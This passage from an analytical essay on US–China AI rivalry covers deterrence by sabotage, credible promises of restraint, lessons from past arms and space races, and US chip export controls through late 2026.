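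MAIM is therefore more convincing as a forecast of what frightened states might do than as a way to keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja want to stabilize it with continual talks, agreed limits and inspections of data centers. Governments on very bad terms are unlikely to manage any of these, so the plan depends on good relations more than they admit. They reply that the threat of sabotage would itself push states to cooperate. This is possible, but a state that has just found saboteurs in its data centers may be unwilling to cooperate.

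Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also try to keep up in AI, watch the other closely, and make its society and data centers harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mueller argues elsewhere that a country can't maximize its protection and also reassure its rival by being easy to hurt.

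### What makes a promise of restraint believable

Patell and Guest look for ways in which the United States could keep its lead and still make its rivals less afraid. By *restraint* they mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy. They call the alternative "trampling". A promise not to trample faces two obstacles:

- *The power shift problem.* A penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power and wealth.
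- *The type shift problem.* A government with peaceful aims may not keep them. New leaders may take over, or the old ones may change once domination is within reach.

A *costly signal* is an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Patell and Guest use the term more broadly, to include acts whose costs change what a state will want to do later. They distinguish four kinds.

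| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does later behavior affect the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | The expense of mobilizing troops |
| Installment costs | Later | No | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | A deposit with a neutral party |

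Troops and foreign bases are signs of a willingness to fight, but such costs are much less useful for showing restraint. To see why, take Patell and Guest's model with some invented numbers. Suppose that a preventive war would mean a loss of 10 for the American government, and that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept up to 10 in sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 110, because avoiding the war also gives it a chance to dominate. The aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces, and installment costs fail for the same reason.

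Tying hands can work, but only if a government would lose at least 100 by breaking its promise. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word, so its rival wouldn't need to know whether the government was aggressive. Embarrassment is unlikely to do that much damage. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained by it, and other countries may no longer be able to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Reducible costs are more promising because they are material and don't depend on anyone's disapproval, though they would have to be just as large.

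The strongest kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, would make it impossible for the United States to trample its rivals. For example, American AI systems might be unable to design superweapons, or might refuse to do so even under orders. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret systems without these limits. Even a harmless research system might invent something an army could use. And each system would have to pass its limits on to its successors, and this could make mistakes in its goals very hard to correct.

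### From diplomacy to escrow

No single measure is likely to be enough, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several. Diplomacy is the easiest. Private assurances prove little, since American officials could give them insincerely, but regular talks would let those officials find out whether a rival believed them and whether it was considering an attack. Officials could also emphasize uses of AI that benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases.

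The United States could also have AI developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. This would add little to its existing commitments, since it has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and, to China, in the Shanghai Communiqué. But American policy moved the other way in 2026, as Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic showed. His department resisted the company's limits on military uses, and it will probably resist a rule about sovereignty as well.

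Other proposals concern American institutions. The president could appoint commanders with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more information about the most secret weapons programs and a say before any first strike. Any such law would need careful wording. For example, a 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Such reforms could backfire, because a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

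*Escrow* is further from current politics. A neutral party would hold something valuable and return it only if the United States kept its word. If the agreement set a return date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping many AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use them remotely with no end date, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a country made rich by AI, and out of reach of its armed forces. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, which would require sensors that neither side could fool. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

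### How doubt helps

All this is hardest if the rival is certain that it is about to be at America's mercy. In practice, it would have at least three doubts: whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample others.

Doubts about the three steps compound, because their probabilities multiply. If Chinese leaders put each step at 50 percent, given the ones before it, they would see a 12.5 percent chance of being trampled, which is below the 20 percent at which war became attractive in the earlier example. At 60 percent for each step, the chance would be about 22 percent, just above that threshold. If they were certain of the first two steps, the United States would have to convince them that the chance of the third, in which it tramples them, was below 20 percent. If they put each of the first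 two steps at 60 percent, it would only have to convince them that the chance of the third was below about 56 percent.

A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would have to last only until then. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little influence over such claims compared with companies that want to impress investors.

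Doubt does less to prevent sabotage than to prevent war. A 12.5 percent chance of being trampled is too low to justify the war in the example, but it is three times the chance that would justify the cyberattack. Reassurance could therefore prevent a war without stopping each side from sabotaging the other's laboratories.

### What good relations add

Patell and Guest argue that other governments are more likely to believe a state with a reputation for restraint, and that such a state has more to lose by breaking its word. They criticize Hendrycks and Khoja, who assert that states can't trust each other, for not considering that a state might deliberately earn trust.

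However, Mueller writes that reputations change slowly, and that foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and believe actions over words. Five days after the date on Patell and Guest's paper, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Whatever the reasons for that war, it probably did not make American promises of restraint more convincing in Beijing. A government that waits until it is close to superintelligence to start improving its reputation will probably be too late.

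Good relations also make peace more valuable. Suppose trade and joint projects raised the declining state's share of a peaceful future from 50 to 60, while a war today was still worth 40. War would then become attractive only if the chance of being trampled exceeded 33 percent, rather than 20. Regular contact also helps a little with the type shift problem, because each meeting gives the rival new evidence about what the other government wants.

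But an aggressive government would also have every reason to stay friendly until it had its advantage. And a rival can learn little about the next administration from its friendship with the current one. So good relations probably can't reassure a state that is sure it will soon be defenseless. They can help more while everyone is still unsure how powerful AI will be, and they make it easier to negotiate more demanding commitments that might still hold later.

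They also do little to reduce fear of the AI itself. A state might sabotage a foreign project because it expects the developers to lose control, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe that even allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion for this reason. A promise not to conquer anyone does not address that concern. The developers would need to show that their system was safe. Friendly governments could help them do this, but only if the developers had good evidence of safety to begin with.

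## What earlier technology races show

Much of the case that hostility makes AI more dangerous rests on theoretical models and a few years of recent events. Earlier technology races offer a longer record, and historians can now read many of their once-secret papers. This record can help show whether rivalry made people less careful, whether enemies could still cooperate, and whether warmer relations were enough to make agreements work.

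### The race against a German bomb

American and British scientists pushed for an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that German physicists were as clever as his own colleagues and had seen the same possibilities.

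That same month, Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that an atomic bomb was out of reach and funded the V-2 rocket instead. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the cost of Germany's wartime nuclear research at about 10 million marks. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, cost $2 billion. The paper estimates that 2 billion marks would have burdened the German economy about as much as that burdened the American one, so the German effort was proportionally about one two-hundredth the size. Historians still argue about how hard the German physicists tried. But according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, they were still struggling in May 1945 to start the kind of chain reaction that Enrico Fermi had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

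The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had started a determined program by about mid-1940. But the Americans were slow to give it up when the evidence changed. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while any real doubt remained. By June 1944 the Secretary of War was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense. By the end of the year even the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have known that Germany was no longer the target, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left.

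It is harder to show that the race made the project careless, because the first test took place on July 16, 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Before the test, two scientists warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to evacuate. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, safety was not a top priority, though Groves took some precautions to avoid lawsuits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) quotes a government-sponsored study that found nobody warned or evacuated the residents, and that radiation in some public areas was 10,000 times higher than rules now allow. Secrecy and the war with Japan explain this neglect better than fear of a German bomb does.

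### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that a "missile gap" was opening and that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The forecasts below give the number of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers. The 1960 forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the later ones from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

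| Source and date of estimate | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles in 1961, according to *Of myths and missiles* by the space historian Dwayne Day. Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, but his government had decided to build only a few of its clumsy first model and wait for a better one.

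One reason the Air Force gave for its higher figure was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability." Its analysts were treating hostility as evidence of strength. They also argued, as Day recounts, that missiles could be hidden anywhere American spy planes had not yet photographed. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the ICBM force more accurately because they started from different assumptions, so the American error came partly from how Americans imagined their enemy.

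*Are you really in a race?*, an essay that applies both episodes to AI, suggests that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the supposed missile gap brought large ICBM forces forward by about five years. These are guesses, and the second is probably too high, since the United States had good reasons to build ICBMs once the Soviet Union had tested one. The essay is more convincing when it advises finding out whether the other side is racing before joining in.

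Governments can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to a dissertation by Houghton. A government that knew only about the German bomb and the missile gap, both cases of overestimating a rival, would be too relaxed about how fast other countries could advance.

### Two fatal accidents in 1967

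The space race is a more direct test of whether haste causes deaths. The American and Soviet programs had fatal accidents within three months of each other, and both countries held inquiries.

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test in Florida killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* records several signs of hurry. The manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and 209 pages of changes to the test procedure arrived the evening before the test. But the board concluded that the procedure changes had not contributed to the accident.

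The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed the fire on "overconfidence and complacency." NASA had used pure oxygen for years without a fire in a spacecraft, so nobody classified the test as dangerous. In testimony to Congress reproduced in *Moonport*, a NASA history, the director of the launch center said his staff had considered the possibility of a fire but had "no concept of the possible viciousness of this fire."

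A footnote in the Senate report supports the opposite view. NASA's head, James Webb, testified that the redesigned capsule included some improvements that engineers had known about before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule." NASA was on that schedule because President Kennedy had promised in 1961 to reach the moon within the decade, largely to beat the Soviet Union. With more time, NASA might also have found the danger before the fire, since the review board later reproduced the fire closely in a full-scale model. The committee still defended the target date as a management tool. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that missing it "would in no way be a political or technical disaster."

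The link between haste and disaster is clearer in the Soviet case. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft. One destroyed the craft, one ended in an explosion that wrecked the launch pad, and one left a hole in the heat shield. The Americans had flown ten Gemini missions in the two years since the last Soviet cosmonaut went up. Soviet leaders wanted a success by May Day, and most of the engineers recommended skipping another uncrewed test. In March a Soviet general blamed the Apollo deaths on American haste and said his country was not in a hurry. Six weeks later Soyuz 1 crashed, killing Vladimir Komarov.

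The inquiry found that the main parachute had jammed in its container. At least three officials had objected to the launch and the majority overruled them, but The Space Review notes that none of the three had thought of the parachute. At least four drop tests had also failed to reveal the fault. The chief designer denied that pressure had caused any errors, though he had an obvious reason to deny it. Soviet leaders took the risk of skipping the extra flight largely because the Americans were ahead, but they would have felt some pressure anyway, because 1967 was the 50th anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

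Neither country launched another crew until October 1968, although the race to the moon was still on. This is weak evidence against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster wouldn't slow an AI race, because losing the moon race would mainly hurt a government's pride. Leaders in an AI race who feared for their country's survival might not wait 18 months.

### Cooperation between enemies

According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*, specialists in the 1950s began using "arms control" to mean "any cooperation between potential enemies" that makes war less likely or less destructive. Arms control in this sense doesn't require friendship, and there were several examples of it during the Cold War.

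In August 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two superpowers the closest they came to nuclear war, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect tests from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three a year, and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, because testing continued underground for decades.

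The Non-Proliferation Treaty of July 1968 commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together while American troops were fighting Soviet-armed forces in Vietnam, because both wanted as few other nuclear powers as possible. Seven weeks after the signing, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate put off its vote, but approved the treaty the following March. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though the treaty is only one of the reasons.

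The Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to prevent accidents between American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other for years. In 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement, signed at a summit in Moscow in May 1972, required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to aim their guns at passing ships. It also set up annual meetings for the two navies to review complaints, but it did not limit either fleet. Soviet leaders went ahead with the summit even though the United States had begun mining the harbors of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, less than three weeks earlier.

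Smallpox threatened both sides. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified campaign from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

These cases show that rivals can cooperate without liking each other. But all of them are successes, so they don't show how often rivals try to cooperate and fail. In each case, the superpowers gave up little that they badly wanted, and cheating was either easy to see or gained little. Better relations may also have helped the agreements happen when they did. The test ban followed a deliberate thaw after the Cuban crisis, and the naval agreement came during *détente*, the period of reduced tension in the 1970s.

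### When better relations were not enough

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of germ weapons. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up a large secret weapons program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in Soviet germ warfare. The program grew throughout détente, even as American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft and shook hands in orbit in July 1975. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

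President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet leaders cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention at least partly because they believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat too. If so, they were in a trust dilemma and misjudged the other side. They may also simply have wanted the weapons, in which case reassurance would not have helped. The convention had no inspections, so neither side could correct a mistaken belief or catch a lie, and friendly summits did not make up for that.

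The Baruch Plan is a less clear test, because relations were already getting worse. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. Each side was asking the other to trust it during the dangerous transition. The United States tested two more atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb. A United Nations commission endorsed the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

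*Are you really in a race?* cites historians who blame both a lack of American interest and Stalin's distrust. The two countries had been allies against Germany only a year earlier, but even during the war they had not trusted each other over the bomb. The Americans had hidden the project from the Soviets, and Soviet spies had penetrated it.

### SALT II and the invasion of Afghanistan

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it, and the Senate never voted on it. The Hudson Institute's *Have Russia and China Killed Nuclear Arms Control* credits the invasion with ending a decline in American defense spending and notes that Carter proposed a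 6 percent increase.

Yet both countries said they would respect the treaty's main limits, and the United States did not exceed them until late 1986. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which were older, stayed in force, and the navies kept to their earlier agreement. In May 1980, less than five months after the invasion, the World Health Organization declared the world free of smallpox.

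The breakdown mostly harmed agreements that were unfinished or not yet begun. The superpowers did not sign another treaty limiting nuclear weapons until December 1987. For AI, this suggests that governments should finish agreements while relations are tolerable, because an agreement that both sides already find useful has a fair chance of surviving a crisis.

### Did arms control ever stop a technology?

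Ted Greenwood found in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technology the United States wanted and could build, a finding Tomasik quoted in the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. It covers only what the country "actually wanted to pursue at the time of agreement". For the Soviet Union, Greenwood allowed one possible exception. SALT II, which never formally took effect, limited the number of warheads that existing missiles could carry.

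In 1987 Greenwood added that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles was arguably more significant. It led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. But he pointed out that the treaty ended one use of a known technology and did not stop technological development.

Later events mostly fit this pattern. When the United States came to want a national missile defense, it withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 treaty that prohibited one. It left the missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. The best candidate for an exception is the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, which the US military had been developing. But the Pentagon had turned against these weapons shortly before the ban, partly because enemies could use cheap ones on American soldiers.

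Greenwood's test is also very hard for any agreement to pass. Governments seldom sign away something they want and can build, so their agreements usually cover other things. The finding shows that treaties rarely override what a great power wants, but a great power may still change its mind, and a treaty can then help reassure it that others are holding back too.

If leaders came to fear their own AI as well as their rival's, they might no longer want to build it quickly, and an agreement would not have to restrain them against their wishes. Without that fear, Greenwood's record is a good reason to expect an agreement to fail.

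### How AI differs

Governments ran the nuclear and space programs, or at least paid for them. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. When President Truman made decisions about the bomb, no private competitor could continue the work without him. AI, by contrast, is being developed by private companies, so two presidents who wanted to slow it down would each have to restrain several companies at home before they could promise each other a slowdown.

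A general ban on AI would also mean giving up far more than a ban on nuclear weapons, because AI has many civilian uses. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call a total ban on military AI unworkable because the technology is already everywhere. They think states could still prohibit particular uses if it were clear what the ban covered and each side could check that the other was complying. *AI and Arms Control*, which reviews cases going back to ancient times, also suggests that narrow agreements could succeed under the right conditions.

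AI models are probably harder to count than missiles, too. American satellites settled the argument over Soviet missiles in 1961 because an ICBM site is large and stays in one place. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and a photograph of a data center doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Today's rivals do know more about each other in one respect than Groves knew about Germany, because companies sell access to their models or publish them. Each side can test the other's released models, though not those that developers keep for internal use. The chips that train the models are easier to count, which is why many proposals for checking an AI agreement begin with them.

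## Chip export controls: a longer lead against better relations

Chips are easier to count and withhold than AI models. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling goods abroad, and since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Supporters argue that a long lead is safer than good relations, because a developer that is far ahead has time to be careful, however its rivals feel about it. But the controls give Chinese leaders reason to think that the United States wants to hold their country back, and so to fear American success in AI.

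### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export license and who gets one. Its October 7, 2022 rule covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and some chipmaking equipment, according to a summary in the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of new rules.

BIS grades chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000, roughly that of Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer the company's best chip. BIS reviews applications to sell the best chips to Chinese companies with a "presumption of denial", so they will almost certainly fail.

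Machines matter for longer than chips, since each one can go on producing chips for years. The United States can't block these sales alone, because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. The American rules therefore exempt countries that adopt similar controls of their own, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

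A company can also use a chip without owning it, by renting time on it over the internet. The Chinese company iFlyTek got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. By 2026 renting had become one of the easiest ways around the controls, and many people doubted that BIS had the power to stop it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill to grant that power, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026.

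### Four years of tightening and loosening

The first rule had gaps. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS underestimated how much a developer could do with a large number of weaker chips and relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips could exchange data, a speed that sellers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. The controls also aimed to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometers (smaller is more advanced), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometer processor.

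BIS tightened the rules that October. Rhodium Group's *All In* called this a big bet, partly because American officials assumed diplomacy could contain the reaction of an economically insecure China. A January 2025 rule would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it after industry and allies protested.

China has similar leverage with rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven of them, including two used in the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October it added five more and extended its controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States had already done with chips. China was responding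 to American tariffs as well as chip controls, so it's hard to tell how much of this the chip controls provoked.

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. It has since extended the pause, but only until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April measures remain in force.

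The United States then loosened its controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the following month BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets strict conditions. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, sales to China must not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Buyers must also keep unauthorized users from renting the chips remotely.

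This time the Chinese government restricted purchases, so reportedly no H200s had reached China by the time of the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

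### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the US government issued a rule to restrict the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies. It requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 750 H200s. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months, so 750 is a low limit for a company that trains leading models. Data centers that share their workloads count as one, and those already above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

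The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials suspect are routes for smuggling chips to China. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it had support beyond the Commerce Department.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the United States was departing from what the two presidents had agreed. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. A few days later, China extended a separate suspension of its limits on critical mineral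 sales to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

### Weighing a lead against goodwill

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's strength is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the laggard's enmity. The table applies that formula to three invented cases.

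| Policy | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the controls | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Sell chips and gain much goodwill | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Sell chips and gain little goodwill | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Selling chips shortens the leader's lead by a third in this example, so the sale is worthwhile only if enmity also falls by more than a third, to below about 0.67. A smaller sale that shortened the lead by a tenth would need to reduce enmity by only a little more than a tenth. The dispute over export controls is therefore largely about how much a given concession would reduce enmity.

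By the same formula, supporters of the controls have a good argument when relations are already bad. If enmity is 0.8, it can rise by only a quarter before it reaches 1, the point at which losing is as bad as a disaster. A restriction that lengthened the lead by more than a quarter would make the leader safer, unless it drove enmity above 1. But if relations are friendly and enmity is 0.3, a leader with a lead of 0.3 is already as careful as it can be. A longer lead would not make it any safer, and new restrictions could easily do harm by raising enmity.

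But the formula leaves out some drawbacks of a longer lead. A country that falls further behind has more reason to consider sabotage or a preventive attack. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it is also less willing to join a mutual pause. The factories that make H200s are in Taiwan, and if China can't buy their chips, it has less to lose from a war that shuts the factories down.

Events in 2026 offer weak evidence about goodwill, most of it in favor of the controls. When the United States offered to sell the H200 to China, the Chinese government limited its own companies' purchases. The United States then restricted the renting of chips, and the summit and the mineral truce survived. But Chinese leaders had little reason to see the H200 offer as friendly, because it followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and its conditions protected American customers and kept the best chips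 from China. And a government can keep a trade truce because it needs the trade, even as it grows more afraid of what the other side will do with superintelligence. That fear is what the model means by enmity, and no one has measured it.

### How far the controls slow Chinese laboratories

Reports from inside Chinese companies suggest that the latest restrictions will hurt them. Moonshot's time between major releases could double. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but The Business Times reports that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These accounts come from unnamed people, and companies may exaggerate the harm from a rule they want the government to drop.

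Doubling the time between releases doesn't necessarily double the gap. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. As long as each release brought a full year's progress, Moonshot would fall only three months further behind. If each release still brought only six months' progress, it would fall another six months behind every year.

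Even a three-month delay is large compared with the present American lead of seven or eight months. If all Chinese developers fell three months further behind, the lead would grow by about 40 percent, and in the race model enmity would have to rise by the same percentage to cancel the benefit.

Chip controls explain only part of the delay. One person told The Business Times that Z.AI was already late partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Those companies would have a commercial reason to do this whatever the state of relations with China.

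Z.AI also showed how a company can adapt. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The company says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size.

The longer record is less impressive. After more than three years of controls, CSIS still measured the American lead in months. It is impossible to know whether China would have caught up entirely without the controls or the gap would be about the same. The controls also had many loopholes for much of that time, so their effect so far may be a poor guide to how well controls without those loopholes would work.

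### Whether the controls build up a competitor

Nvidia has long argued that the controls push China into making its own chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share was 34 percent and Huawei's was 28 percent in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year before, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026).

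Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the figures do show that Chinese chipmakers gained customers. They are much weaker evidence of how good the chips are, because Chinese companies would buy more Chinese chips even if those chips had not improved, since the alternative was hard to get. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia was still ahead in training the most advanced models, the use that matters most for the race.

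After the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Chinese companies may still have wanted American chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, even as demand for computing power grew.

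That decision is probably the best evidence on the question. China accepted a shortage of computing power now to depend less on the United States later. If the controls had been its only reason for making its own chips, it would have welcomed the H200. Being cut off may well have caused this preference for self-reliance, but offering chips again did not reverse it. The United States can therefore expect less from future concessions and threats as China's own chips improve.

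The value of the controls therefore depends on when the danger arrives. If superintelligence is two or three years away, the controls will have worked even if China's chip industry catches up in ten, because that will be too late to affect the race. If it is 15 years away, the United States may have given up China's lasting dependence on American chips in return for a short delay.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

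A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful. In the race model the leader always does, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. Real governments may want the wide margin. The January rule gave "technological superiority" as a goal, and Bessent called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using. His argument is partly about safety, since defenders benefit from having the better AI, but neither statement describes the lead as time that developers could spend on testing.

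The United States' use of its lead in 2025 and 2026 isn't encouraging. Companies cut the time for outside testing, and Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to put speed before care. The voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026 are only a small step toward more caution.

Export controls lengthen the lead of the country as a whole, not of any one company. A company that is eight months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of the next American company, so only the government could use most of the lead for safety, for example by requiring every American developer to do two more months of testing. Export controls are therefore a much better safety policy when combined with domestic safety rules, because without such rules the controls mostly help American companies win.

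### The "chips for safety" bargain

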